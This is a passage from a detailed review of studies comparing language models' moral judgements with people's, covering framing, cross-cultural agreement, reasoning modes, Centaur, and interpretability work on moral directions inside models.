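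If this difference is real, a model could match people on plain dilemmas and then fail when family members are involved. But the evidence is weak, because the human effects differ by only four points and come from 20 dilemmas, while the models' averages come from the full set. A different choice of 20 dilemmas might have changed the order.

Sauter and Schirmer also found that models that matched people on the plain dilemmas didn't necessarily react to context as people did. In their published comparison, GPT-4o-mini agreed with people most on the plain dilemmas, at 65%. The small model OpenHermes-2.5 had only 35% agreement, but its changes in response to emotion correlated more strongly with people's, at 0.61 against GPT-4o-mini's 0.50. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation must be above about 0.45 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Only 3 of the 18 correlations in the comparison are that large,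 even though it lists the best model from each provider. The study therefore gives little evidence that any model reacts to context as people do, but it is too small to rule this out.

The question also asked for an action, such as "I kill the leader", rather than a verdict on one, so these results describe choices more directly than moral judgements.

According to Schröder and colleagues, a 2024 study by Garcia and others compared framing effects in people and language models directly, and found that the models changed their moral judgements more than people did when the framing changed. Together with the rewording test, this suggests that these models reacted too little to some changes and too much to others.

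### One answer where people give many

A model that matches people's average rating may still not reproduce the spread of their ratings. For the original scenarios that Schröder and colleagues used, the standard deviation of people's ratings ranged from 1.0 to 2.4 points. When GPT-4o-mini rated each of these scenarios ten times, the standard deviation of its ratings was below 0.3 for all but one.

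This is partly a result of how researchers ask the question. Asking one model ten times is more like asking one person ten times than like asking ten people. Some researchers have tried to get more variety by describing a different person in each prompt and telling the model to answer as that person. Studies that Schröder and colleagues review found that the answers still varied less than people's. A simpler approach would be to ask the model what percentage of people would choose each answer, and score the prediction with cross-entropy. A model can predict that people will disagree even if it always gives the same answer itself.

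Models have also become more decisive about hard cases. Most of the models that Shi and Scherrer tested were uncertain about the ambiguous dilemmas. Sauter and Schirmer used dilemmas from the same collection and found that 19 of their 22 models usually followed the rule. Newer models from most developers did so more firmly than older ones. The collection's designers chose these dilemmas because neither action was clearly better, so a model that nearly always gives the same answer probably fails to reflect a real division among people.

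The Moral Machine's dilemmas show the same tendency. Kazuhiro Takemoto gave them to language models in *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024). Like the website's visitors, the models favoured saving humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. They differed from the visitors on other questions, and some models favoured less fit people over fit ones. A model that shares people's preference may still apply it too strongly, as GPT-4 did in the self-driving-car test that MINT Lab cites.

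Language models disagree with each other. On the Reddit posts, pairs of models gave the same verdict 63% to 77% of the time. Combining several models would produce a wider spread of answers, but there is no reason to expect this spread to match the disagreement among people, because it comes from differences in training rather than in upbringing, religion or experience.

### Languages and cultures

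Most of the human ratings discussed so far come from English speakers, and many of them from the United States. Language models also learn mostly from English text, so they may match Americans better than they match other people.

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 publicly downloadable models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The models had between 2 billion and 70 billion weights and included the recent Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. The most useful part of the study uses UniMoral, a collection of dilemmas that speakers of each language judged in that language, so translation errors can't affect these results and the models don't have to match American answers.

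| Language | Agreement with its own speakers (F1) |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

The large differences may not come entirely from a poor understanding of Indian or Arab morality. When two possible answers are equally common, a program that always gives the same one scores 0.33, and a program that guesses at random scores about 0.5, so the Hindi score is worse than guessing. This may be because some models gave nearly the same answer to every question in Hindi, which would suggest trouble with the language or the task. Hindi speakers may also disagree more than English speakers do, which would lower the noise ceiling. Comparing each score with the agreement among that language's speakers would help separate these explanations.

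Results on a collection of Chinese dilemmas support the idea that language ability isn't the whole problem. Chinese annotators supplied the answers, and the researchers translated the dilemmas into the other five languages. The models did best in Russian, with an F1 of only 0.51, and scored slightly lower in Chinese, English and Spanish. If the models had learned Chinese moral views mainly from Chinese text, asking in Chinese should have given a clear advantage. All the scores were low, even in English, where these models did best on nearly every other test.

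By contrast, the models did better in English on collections originally written in English. In English, they reached 0.93 on the commonsense cases from ETHICS and 0.72 on the rule-breaking cases that Jin and colleagues wrote, including the deli queue and the cannonball. They probably scored higher on ETHICS because it leaves out divisive subjects.

Research on other models gives more mixed results on cultural differences. Schröder and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Dillion and others found that GPT-4o's answers closely matched people's across various cultural contexts. They also cite a study which found that language models failed to reproduce cultural differences even when the prompt described a person from the culture in question. These results could both be correct, because people in different countries agree about many acts. A model that always gave the most common answer worldwide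 would match every culture fairly well but predict none of the differences between them. A better test would check the model's answers in cases where two cultures disagree.

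## Whether the same verdicts come from the same reasoning

A language model that gives the same verdicts as people may reach them in a different way. Psychologists can't observe a person's judgement while it forms, so they change one fact in a case and measure how far verdicts move. In the lake study, some participants changed their verdicts when only the number of people who wanted the new fishing hook changed, which suggests that they imagined everyone using it. Researchers can make the same change for people and for language models and compare the shifts.

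This method is better at finding differences between two processes than at showing that they are the same. Suppose a person and a model both rate the switch case acceptable and the push case unacceptable. Both verdicts may depend on the use of physical force, or the model may have learned the usual answers from published discussions of trolley problems. If adding a detail changes the person's verdict but not the model's, the two process the case differently, provided both understood the detail and use the rating scale in the same way. If both verdicts change in the same way, several explanations remain possible, just as most trolley results fit both Cushman's theory and Mikhail's.

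### Doing nothing and saying no

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found that language models had a stronger omission bias than people, which is a preference for doing nothing even when acting would turn out better. The models also had a yes-no bias, a tendency to favour one of those two words whatever the question, so their answers depended on whether "yes" meant acting or refraining. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, cite the study as part of the evidence that morally irrelevant factors can change models' judgements.

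Researchers can separate the two biases by asking both whether to act and whether to refrain. Suppose a model answers yes 30% of the time when asked whether to push the man (the numbers here are invented). When asked whether to refrain from pushing him, it will answer yes 70% of the time if its only bias is toward inaction, and 30% of the time if its only bias is toward the word "no". A figure of 50% would mean that both biases are present and equally strong on the scale of the Bradley-Terry formula.

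The model that is biased only toward answering "no" has no bias toward either pushing or refraining. But a researcher who asked only whether to push would get the answer "no" 70% of the time, and might mistake this for a human-like aversion to pushing.

### Different motives behind the same verdict

In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) used a story in which a doctor either keeps quiet about fraudulent billing or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. In an earlier study, two samples of 125 and 742 people had rated the doctor's moral character and how strongly the doctor was motivated by duty, a wish to help others, self-interest, and hostility towards a colleague. Wu and Dreher gave the same task to five language models, with prompts describing people similar to the participants in age, gender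 and student status.

The models' average character ratings for the four versions of the story correlated with the smaller sample's at 0.90 to 0.95, but a high correlation across only four averages is weak evidence of agreement. Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.92 even though it rated the silent doctor and the one who went to the newspaper almost identically, at 4.09 and 4.08 on a six-point scale.

The motives showed a clearer difference. The table gives the average change in each rating when the doctor reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet.

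| Rating | People | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People's and models' ratings both showed that reporting the fraud reflected well on the doctor. But people didn't think the doctor who reported it wanted to help others any more than the one who stayed silent did, and they suspected the doctor who reported it of more hostility. Every model rated that doctor as wanting more to help, and three of the five rated that doctor as less hostile. Rescaling the models' ratings can't remove these differences, because it can't turn a clear rise into no change or a fall into a rise.

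Hostility also counted for significantly less in the character ratings of four of the five models than in people's. Each extra point of hostility went with a human character rating about 0.14 points lower, after allowing for the other motives and the version of the story. This may explain why the verdicts matched when the motives did not. Going by the human figure, a rise of 0.66 in hostility would lower the character rating by only about 0.09 points, so a model can leave hostility out and still get the rating nearly right.

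These links don't show that anyone inferred a motive first and then used it to reach a verdict, because people and models gave both ratings together. Depending on the model, 45% to 71% of answers also gave the maximum score on all three questions about duty. Having so many scores at the maximum can weaken a statistical link even when the underlying process is the same. The changes in the wish to help are stronger evidence, since all five models differed from people in the same direction.

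The two human samples also read slightly different stories. The smaller sample read about recent events in their own team, while the larger sample read a version in which they had heard about the events later. The larger sample rated the doctor's sense of duty 0.34 points lower, but no model's ratings differed by more than 0.07 between the two stories. The samples also differed in age and recruitment, so the story may not have caused the difference in human ratings.

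### Groups of models

People who discuss a dilemma together become more willing to accept harm to one person for the sake of several. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, tested whether language models do the same. Six models rated moral dilemmas from 1 to 7, either alone or in groups of two or three copies of the same model. Each group discussed the dilemma for six rounds and tried to agree, then each copy gave a final rating privately.

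Groups of models accepted harmful acts more than single models did in personal dilemmas such as the push case. On average, the group setting raised the odds of a higher rating by about 80%. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas such as the switch case. All six models became more accepting in groups, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three.

So models and people shift in the same direction. To find out why people shift, Marta Rokosz and others used scenarios that varied whether acting or doing nothing had the better outcome, and whether the better option respected or broke a moral rule. They concluded in 2025 that people in groups pay more attention to outcomes, but do not care less about rules or become more willing to act.

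Keshmirian and colleagues gave the same kind of scenarios to the models. Averaged over all six models, groups differed significantly from single models only when acting had the better outcome and respected the rule. The researchers interpret this as greater attention to outcomes, as in people. But more respect for rules or a greater readiness to act would also raise approval in these scenarios, so attention to outcomes is only one possible explanation.

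Individual models differed from this average. GPT-4.1, for instance, shifted only in scenarios where breaking a rule gave the better outcome. On a separate questionnaire, five of the six models in groups became more willing to endorse harming someone for a greater good. The researchers conclude that models and people become more utilitarian for different reasons.

That conclusion is less certain than the shift itself. The average result and GPT-4.1's result only just reach statistical significance (p = 0.045 and 0.049), and the study made many such comparisons. The paper is also inconsistent about impartiality, meaning equal concern for strangers and friends. The text reports that impartiality rose in groups, but the table shows a significant fall in three models and no clear change in the other three. The study should be repeated with an added condition in which a single model reconsiders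 its own answer for six rounds. If that model shifted as much as the groups did, discussion with others would not be the cause.

### The narrator's feelings

In Greene's theory, an emotional response in the person judging produces many moral verdicts. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, instead studied how a model responds to emotion in the story. They took 4,678 situations from the Reddit forum, chosen because people disagree about them, and had GPT-5.1 add a feeling to each. For example, in one version of "Buying a purebred puppy from a reputable breeder instead of adopting from a shelter", the narrator does this "feeling joy", and in another, "feeling remorse".

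Positive feelings generally raised the seven models' ratings of how acceptable the act was, and negative feelings usually lowered them. The effect was large in Qwen3 8B, a small model, whose ratings rose by 1.21 points on a seven-point scale with positive feelings and fell by 1.15 with negative ones. GPT-5.1's ratings rose by only 0.12 and fell by 0.24. Gemini 3 Flash's ratings fell slightly in both cases.

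A test with clearer answers used claims from ETHICS about what people deserve. For example, it's reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it's your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. When Saim and Jiang added the same feeling to both kinds of claim, Llama 3.1 8B rated the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones in up to 20% of the sets, and GPT-5.1 did so in at most 4%.

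The researchers conclude that people don't show these shifts, but they tested only four people, who rated 100 of the situations. On average, positive feelings raised their acceptability ratings slightly, by 0.20 points, and negative feelings raised them by 0.25. The result for negative feelings comes almost entirely from one person, whose ratings rose by 0.85. Without that person, the average change would be 0.04. The study therefore shows that stated feelings strongly affect small models' judgements, but it can't establish how they affect people's.

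It's also debatable whether a model should ignore the narrator's feelings. The models judged acts more acceptable when the narrator felt remorse, even though remorse is a negative feeling, and less acceptable when the narrator felt relief. Remorse suggests that someone recognises a wrong, and many people would take this into account. The smell and picnic stories that Shaw and colleagues used are a better test of whether irrelevant mood affects judgement, because they have nothing to do with the person being judged.

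### Judging someone by several acts

Most tests ask about one act at a time, but people often judge someone who has done both good and bad things. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how ten recent models combine two acts into one judgement. They first described two people by one act each, asked each model which person was morally better, and used the answers to score 229 acts. They then asked the same question with two acts per person.

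The study used Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players. Elo is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units, and a 35-point advantage gives a 55% chance of being chosen. If models simply added the scores of a person's two acts, two people with the same total should rank equally.

The sum of the scores explained 73% of the variation in the models' rankings, but extreme acts counted for more than their scores implied. The researchers compared people who had one extreme virtue and one minor wrong, such as rescuing a stranger from a burning building and punching a friend, with people who had two minor virtues. The average totals were almost equal, at 2,119 and 2,120, yet people with the extreme virtue ranked 35 points higher on average, and all ten models ranked them higher.

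In 1974, Dwight Riskey and Michael Birnbaum studied how people judge combinations of good and bad deeds. The worst deed dominated people's judgements, and good deeds only partly made up for it. This seems to conflict with the models' preference for a rescuer who also punched a friend, though the studies used different acts and questions.

Zhang and colleagues also put ten of the comparisons to 25 people. Where one person's acts had a much higher total, the participants agreed with the models' ranking 91% of the time. Five comparisons were between someone with an extreme virtue and a minor wrong and someone with two minor virtues. On these, the participants agreed with the models only 62% of the time, while all ten models ranked the same person higher.

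The researchers describe the models as more uniform than people, but the comparison is uneven because a model's ranking combines many choices, while the 62% counts individual human choices. When the human choices are combined too, they agree with the models on all five comparisons, with majorities of 56% to 72%. People may therefore give extreme virtues extra weight, as the models do. A fair test would compare how often individual human and model answers favour each option.

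### Switching extended reasoning on

Users can now choose whether some models reason at length before answering. The two modes resemble fast and slow thinking in dual-process theory, and a model's reasoning is easier to control than deliberation in people. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 scenarios, both with extended reasoning on and with it off or at its lowest setting. The models gave a yes-or-no verdict and picked the ethical theory that best described their reasoning, such as utilitarian or deontological.

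| Model | Verdicts that changed | Theory labels that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% |

Reasoning rarely changed a verdict. It changed the theory label more often, but this doesn't show that the models reached the same verdict in a different way. There were six labels but only two verdicts, so a label could change more easily. Models also gave different labels in 4% to 22% of scenarios when asked the same question three times in the same mode, so chance could explain much of the change. And a model's label for its own reasoning may not describe what produced the verdict.

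With extended reasoning off, the models disagreed on 21 of the 100 scenarios. Turning reasoning on raised the average number of model pairs that agreed on these scenarios from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. However, Madur chose these scenarios because the models had disagreed on them, and some of that disagreement would probably disappear if the models were asked again with reasoning still off. Agreement over all 100 scenarios hardly changed.

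Claude averaged 33 tokens (words or parts of words) of extra reasoning per answer, while Qwen averaged 2,639. Claude's verdicts may therefore have been stable only because it did little extra reasoning. The study had no human participants, but Rehren's analysis of experiments on people also found that interfering with deliberation had no significant effect on verdicts. Both results count against a simple version of dual-process theory in which more thinking makes verdicts more utilitarian, but they can't show that slow reasoning works the same way in people and models.

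### Centaur as a model of the mind

Marcel Binz and others created Centaur, the model from the rewording test, by fine-tuning Llama on choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments, which they rewrote as text. The experiments covered memory, learning, decision-making and other tasks. Centaur predicted people's choices better than models designed for the individual tasks. Its creators consider a model that can predict behaviour in any domain an important step towards a unified theory of the mind.

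In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) reply that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition. They argue that a theory of the mind has to propose mechanisms, such as how memories form and fade, and that these should rule out some behaviour. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones. But Centaur could learn to predict that pattern as easily as the real one if it appeared in the training data, so its success doesn't explain why people behave one way and not the other.

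They also point out that Centaur and the human participants did different tasks. Many participants saw pictures or had to respond quickly, whereas Centaur received a written description. Giving people the written version would show how much of their behaviour depends on the original format.

Their objection to Centaur's size seems weaker. They note that it has 70 billion weights, about 7,000 for every choice in its training data, which suggests that it could fit almost anything. But most of those weights came from the Llama model, which had learned them from general text. Fine-tuning left them unchanged and trained only a small set of added weights, so the ratio greatly overstates how freely Centaur could adapt to the experiments.

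In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) call it an "ascription fallacy" to infer human-like mechanisms from human-like results. An aeroplane flies without flapping its wings, so its flight doesn't explain how birds fly. They also tested other language models on the multistep decision task that Daw, Gershman and colleagues used to separate model-based from model-free learning. These models were given only information about the task's structure and weren't trained on human choices in it. They predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Centaur's success on the task is therefore poor evidence that it has acquired human learning mechanisms, though results from one task provide little evidence about the other 159 experiments.

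Orr and colleagues report that an early version of the Centaur paper presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, but the version published in *Nature* uses the phrase only in its conclusion and makes no strong claim. Centaur can help explain behaviour without being an explanation itself, as when Binz and others used it to improve an explicit model of choice. This answers the critics' claim that Centaur leads away from a theory of the mind, but only if researchers go on to turn its predictions into mechanisms.

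Centaur did no better than the original Llama model on the reworded moral scenarios, so even the claim that it predicts human moral judgement is in doubt.

### A proof about learning from behaviour

Iris van Rooij and others have argued that this approach has a mathematical limit. They proved that learning human-like behaviour from observations is intractable in general, meaning that the time needed grows so quickly with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could solve large cases. The proof shows that an efficient method for learning such behaviour would also efficiently solve a problem that computer scientists believe has no efficient solution.

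Counting cases illustrates the difficulty, although it isn't the proof. With a hundred yes-or-no facts, rather than the earlier example's ten, there are about 10³⁰ possible cases, far more than anyone could observe. If behaviour can depend on the facts in any way at all, a learner may be unable to infer anything about the other cases from those it has seen.

The proof that the problem is hard in general rules out a method guaranteed to work on every version of it, including versions where behaviour follows no pattern a learner could find. It doesn't show that every particular version is hard. Moral verdicts on everyday acts follow many simple patterns, and people learn to predict each other's verdicts from limited experience. The proof is compatible with the success of Delphi and the Moral Machine network because each covers a narrow domain.

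It does count against assuming that success in a narrow domain can be extended to all human behaviour just by adding data. It also does not show how a successful learner works. A network that predicts verdicts well in a limited domain might have learned to combine facts as the mind does, or it might have learned a shortcut that works only for cases in that domain.

### Performance and competence

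Julia Haas and others (2026) distinguish moral performance from moral competence in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature*. A model performs well if it gives acceptable answers, whatever produced them, while competence also requires giving them for the right reasons. They argue that current tests mostly measure performance, and that better tests must check more than whether the answers are acceptable.

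A model may reach the right verdict from memory, so a test of moral competence has to use cases it can't have memorised. The test also has to check that the verdict changes with the morally relevant facts and stays the same when only irrelevant ones change. The rewording and distractor studies test parts of this. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) also test whether a model can find the relevant facts in the first place. They argue that most written cases make this too easy, because the writer has already removed irrelevant details and used words such as "steal" or "lie" that point to what matters.

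Six models received 12 published cases and 12 new ones that mixed the important facts with irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded words. For each case, the models listed the relevant features, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and identified what further information would be useful. Members of the public answered the same questions. Nearly 600 judges in each experiment then compared answers in pairs without knowing which came from a model.

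On the published cases, four of the six models were better than people at picking out the relevant features. GPT-4o did best, with a Bradley-Terry score 0.33 above the human answers, so judges would prefer its answer about 58% of the time. On the new cases, no model was significantly better than people, and three were worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropped from 0.14 above the human answers to 0.35 below them, so judges would prefer its answer only about 41% of the time. The models were still about as good as people at explaining why features mattered and drawing clear conclusions.

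This fits the idea that models depended on the author to point out what mattered, but the experiments changed several things at once. The new cases were unpublished as well as cluttered, so the models may have done worse because they couldn't rely on memory. Kilov and colleagues also picked the best human answer to each case, which is a higher standard than the average person's answer and may have been higher in one experiment than in the other. Professional philosophers did no better than the public on the new cases, either because they are no better at this task or because the judges couldn't recognise a better answer.

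Zhu and Lazar reach a more optimistic conclusion, although Lazar also co-wrote the study with the new cases. They re-examined MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas for which experts had written checklists of points that a good analysis should cover. Leading models covered only about 60% to 75% of the points when they analysed the dilemmas freely. Zhu and Lazar thought this comparison unfair, because a sensible analysis doesn't mention every consideration, so they asked the models to write checklists, as the experts had done.

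The checklists from three leading models included 84% to 89% of the experts' points, as well as many points the experts had left out. Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of the experts' points were more specific than the benchmark's instructions allowed. When they had these rewritten in more general terms, the models' average score for free analysis rose from 71% to 89%.

These results are good evidence that the low scores came partly from the test, but weaker evidence of good moral reasoning. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights, a very small model, wrote checklists that covered 81% of the experts' points, and the 8-billion version of Llama 3.1 did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. A long list of standard considerations, such as who might get hurt and what the alternatives are, will match many expert points whatever the dilemma. More general wording would also make the points easier for anyone to satisfy.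 Without human analyses scored in the same way, nobody knows whether 71% or 89% is better than a person would do.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Knowing which considerations can matter is different from noticing which ones do matter in a cluttered story, and Zhu and Lazar accept that a model could write good checklists and still fail in messier situations. Neither study shows that the considerations a model lists produce its verdict. To test that, researchers could remove a fact that the model called decisive, leave the rest of the story unchanged, and ask both the model and people for new verdicts. If people's verdicts changed but the model's didn't, the model's stated reason probably didn't produce its verdict.

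## Moral structure inside trained language models

Researchers can record every number a language model computes as it processes a story, and they can change some of those numbers to see whether the model's moral verdict changes. This lets them check whether the model formed parts for moral judgement during training, even though its designers built none in.

### Wentworth's prediction

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), John Wentworth argued that systems trained to predict the world would probably form a simple representation of human values. He contrasted them with a program that simulates every molecule in a group of people. That program could predict whatever the people did, so their values would be somewhere in the simulation, but they would be very hard to locate, just as it would be hard to pick out a tree from a list of the molecules in a forest.

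Neural networks are easier to search. Some contain a neuron, or a simple combination of neurons, that is active when the input shows a tree. Wentworth thinks this is because networks can't keep track of every detail and have to use summaries. The concept of a tree includes the information that is relevant far from the tree and leaves out the rest, such as the exact pattern of the bark. He calls such a concept a natural abstraction. He thinks "human" is another, and that it includes information about human values, much as "tree" includes information about branching patterns. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would represent human values simply, but only about a 10% chance that ordinary training would go on to produce an AI that pursues those values.

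Wentworth later endorsed a narrower claim, that only the inputs to human values are natural abstractions, and is now undecided about the values themselves. Under this narrower claim, a network might have clear concepts of injury, promises and ownership but no simple representation of how much people care about each. Evidence that a model represents moral topics therefore supports his later claim more than his original one.

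### Probes, autoencoders and interventions

At each layer, a language model produces a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every word or part of a word in the text. In a small model, this list may contain 2,048 numbers, which researchers treat as the coordinates of a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space.

A linear probe finds such a direction from labelled examples. It computes

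score = w · h + b,

which means multiplying each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adding up the results and adding a constant b. Researchers might adjust the weights until sentences about cruelty get positive scores and neutral sentences get negative ones. The list of weights, w, is then the direction for cruelty.

Researchers compare two directions by scaling each to length 1, multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding the products, which gives the cosine of the angle between them. In an invented example where a hidden state has only two numbers, the direction for cruelty is (1, 0) and the direction for betrayal is (0.6, 0.8). The cosine is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, an angle of about 53°. Moving a hidden state one unit along the cruelty direction would also raise its betrayal score by 0.6. The betrayal score would not change if the cosine were 0, and would rise by a full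 unit if the cosine were 1, because the two directions would then be the same.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that finds directions without labels. It learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large set. Because only a few features are active at a time, people can often tell what one responds to by reading the passages that activate it most.

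A model may contain information that has no effect on its answers, so a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe detects. To test whether it does, researchers intervene by adding a direction to the hidden state (steering), removing a direction or a component, or copying activity from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another.

In 2022, Patrick Schramowski and others reported that a language model's representations of acts varied along a single "moral direction" that roughly matched people's views of right and wrong. Researchers have since looked for several such directions and tested their effects.

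### Directions for moral topics

Much of this research uses moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others developed. It holds that people's moral concerns include care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. The theory groups care, fairness and liberty as concerns that protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as concerns that bind people into communities.

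In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for the five original concerns in 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 billion to 70 billion weights. They used a little over 200 short scenarios for each concern and a similar number about breaches of social convention. To find a direction for care, for instance, they subtracted the average hidden state for the convention scenarios from the average for the care scenarios.

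Reddit posts that people had labelled as being about a moral concern tended to score higher on that concern's direction than comparison posts did. This was true of all five concerns in all seven models that had only been pretrained, so the directions must come from learning to predict text rather than from later training on people's preferences.

The separation on real posts was modest, although Yu and colleagues call the directions highly separable. It was clearest in Qwen2.5-7B, where a post about a concern scored higher than a comparison post about 66% of the time on average (guessing would give 50%). The true figure may be lower, because the researchers reported the layer where the separation was largest. Still, Reddit posts are very different from one-sentence scenarios, so even a modest result suggests that the directions don't just reflect how the scenarios were worded.

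The directions can affect a model's answers. The researchers steered each model by adding a direction to its hidden state, or subtracting it, while the model answered a questionnaire about the same five concerns. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, adding the direction raised the model's score for that concern and subtracting it lowered the score, roughly in proportion to the size of the change. As before, the researchers chose the layer that responded best. Steering lowered general-knowledge scores by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models tested. The questionnaire also asks about general attitudes, so the result doesn't show that the same directions determine verdicts on particular acts.

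Sparse autoencoders gave a more detailed but less reliable picture. In one Llama model, some of the features most closely aligned with care responded to descriptions of physical suffering and others to emotional distress. But GPT-5.1, with human reviewers checking its work, also assigned to care a feature in a Qwen model that responded to descriptions of low-calorie food. Steering with ten features at once had a stronger effect than steering with the original direction in 17 of 20 cases, so the features do influence answers, even if some of their labels are wrong.

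### How the directions relate to each other

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measures the angles between the directions. Reblitz-Richardson trained a separate probe for each of six concerns on three small models from the Allen Institute for AI, with about 1.5 billion to 7 billion weights. Each probe learned from 32 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, that were similar in length, structure and topic.

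In the smallest model, the average cosine between the six directions was 0.26, an angle of about 75°, so the directions are mostly distinct but have something in common. The cosines would be close to 1 if the model had only a general detector of moral content, and close to 0 if it represented the concerns as unrelated. For comparison, six probes for non-moral properties such as tense, topic and sentiment had an average cosine of 0.013.

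It isn't clear that the moral directions share anything specifically moral. Sentences about cruelty, betrayal and degradation are all emotionally charged, whereas tense and topic have little to do with each other. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that he didn't compare the moral directions with a set of emotional but non-moral ones. The probes may also be responding largely to vocabulary, since they were at least 94% accurate at the first layer, where a model has done little to combine words into meanings.

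Training produces this structure quickly. Before training, the probes did no better than chance and the average cosine was 0.06. After 5,000 training steps, the probes were 97% accurate and the cosine had risen to 0.34. The cosine then fell slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000, which suggests that further training refined the differences between the concerns.

Neither study found the two groups that moral foundations theory predicts. The cosines that Reblitz-Richardson publishes for one layer of the smallest model average about 0.265 for pairs of concerns in the same group and 0.260 for pairs in different groups. His formal test couldn't have confirmed the theory, because six concerns can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even the best possible result would have had a one-in-ten probability of arising by chance. Yu and colleagues studied more models. Fairness was closer to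 authority than to care in 12 of their 14 models, and loyalty and authority were hard to tell apart in all of them.

The studies agree less about what the structure is. Reblitz-Richardson found care and sanctity together most often, but sanctity stood apart from the other four concerns in most of the models that Yu and colleagues tested. The studies used different models and methods, so the exact arrangement may depend on how researchers choose examples and calculate directions.

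Yu and colleagues see the separate directions as evidence for theories with several kinds of moral concern and against Gray and Schein's view that moral judgement always depends on perceived harm. That conclusion seems too strong. Stories about traitors and contaminated food use different words and describe different events, so a model that predicts text would have to distinguish them even if people condemned both for the harm they perceived.

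A similar problem affects Reblitz-Richardson's test with dilemmas. He trained probes on cases where two concerns conflict, such as a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. The directions for the two concerns accounted for about 12% of a typical dilemma direction, compared with 4% for two unrelated concerns. He suggests that most of the rest represents the conflict itself. But the probes learned to tell dilemmas from neutral sentences, not from stories where the same concerns agree. The rest could therefore reflect the conflict or other differences between the dilemmas and the neutral sentences, such as the dilemmas' more narrative style.

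### Moral content or the word "morally"

Even a component that changes a language model's moral verdict may not be specific to morality. For example, a model might complete "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "justified" or "wrong". A component that affects this choice could be responding to the theft, to being asked for a judgement of any kind, or just to the word "morally".

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) separated these possibilities in 14 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 billion to 14 billion weights. The researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in only a few words, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Some pairs differed morally. Others differed in prudence, manners, artistic quality or the strength of evidence, and a third set described better and worse things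 without judging anyone's conduct. Five people who didn't know the purpose of the study rated the pairs, and the researchers kept 227. On a moral rating scale from 0 to 3, the moral pairs averaged 2.8 and the pairs about other standards averaged 0.2.

The researchers looked at attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier words. They used a separate set of moral pairs to pick out ten heads in each model that seemed specific to moral content. They then copied each head's output from one version of a new pair into the other and measured how much the model's answer changed.

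These heads accounted for no larger a share of the effect on moral pairs than on pairs about manners or prudence, although they should have if they responded to moral content. With "morally" in the prompt, the ratio of the two shares was 1.00. Without the word, it was 0.90, so the heads mattered slightly less for moral pairs. They also mattered when something good or bad happened to a person and nobody's conduct was in question.

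This is good evidence that these models use many of the same components to judge a theft, a rude remark and a risky shortcut. Liga and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses and analyses before running any model on the new pairs, and they found the same pattern in individual neurons. The heads also mattered beyond the short phrases. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, removing them reduced the difference between the model's answers to acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads. But more than half of the difference remained, and some of it could come from parts of the model that are more specific to moral judgement.

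The models distinguish moral cases from other kinds. When prompted to complete what a phrase was "a matter of", 81% to 92% of the time they gave the highest probability to the standard that people had chosen. In seven of the eight models tested this way, removing or replacing the direction for moral words weakened the model's preference for the better version of a moral pair by 2% to 11%, and affected other pairs less or not at all. So information about the kind of standard has a small effect on the verdict, in addition to the effect of the shared mechanism.

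Psychologists disagree about the same question in people. Elliot Turiel argued that moral judgement is a domain of its own, distinct from judgements about convention. Others treat it as one use of a general capacity to evaluate conduct. The models fit the second view better, though that doesn't show which view is right about people.

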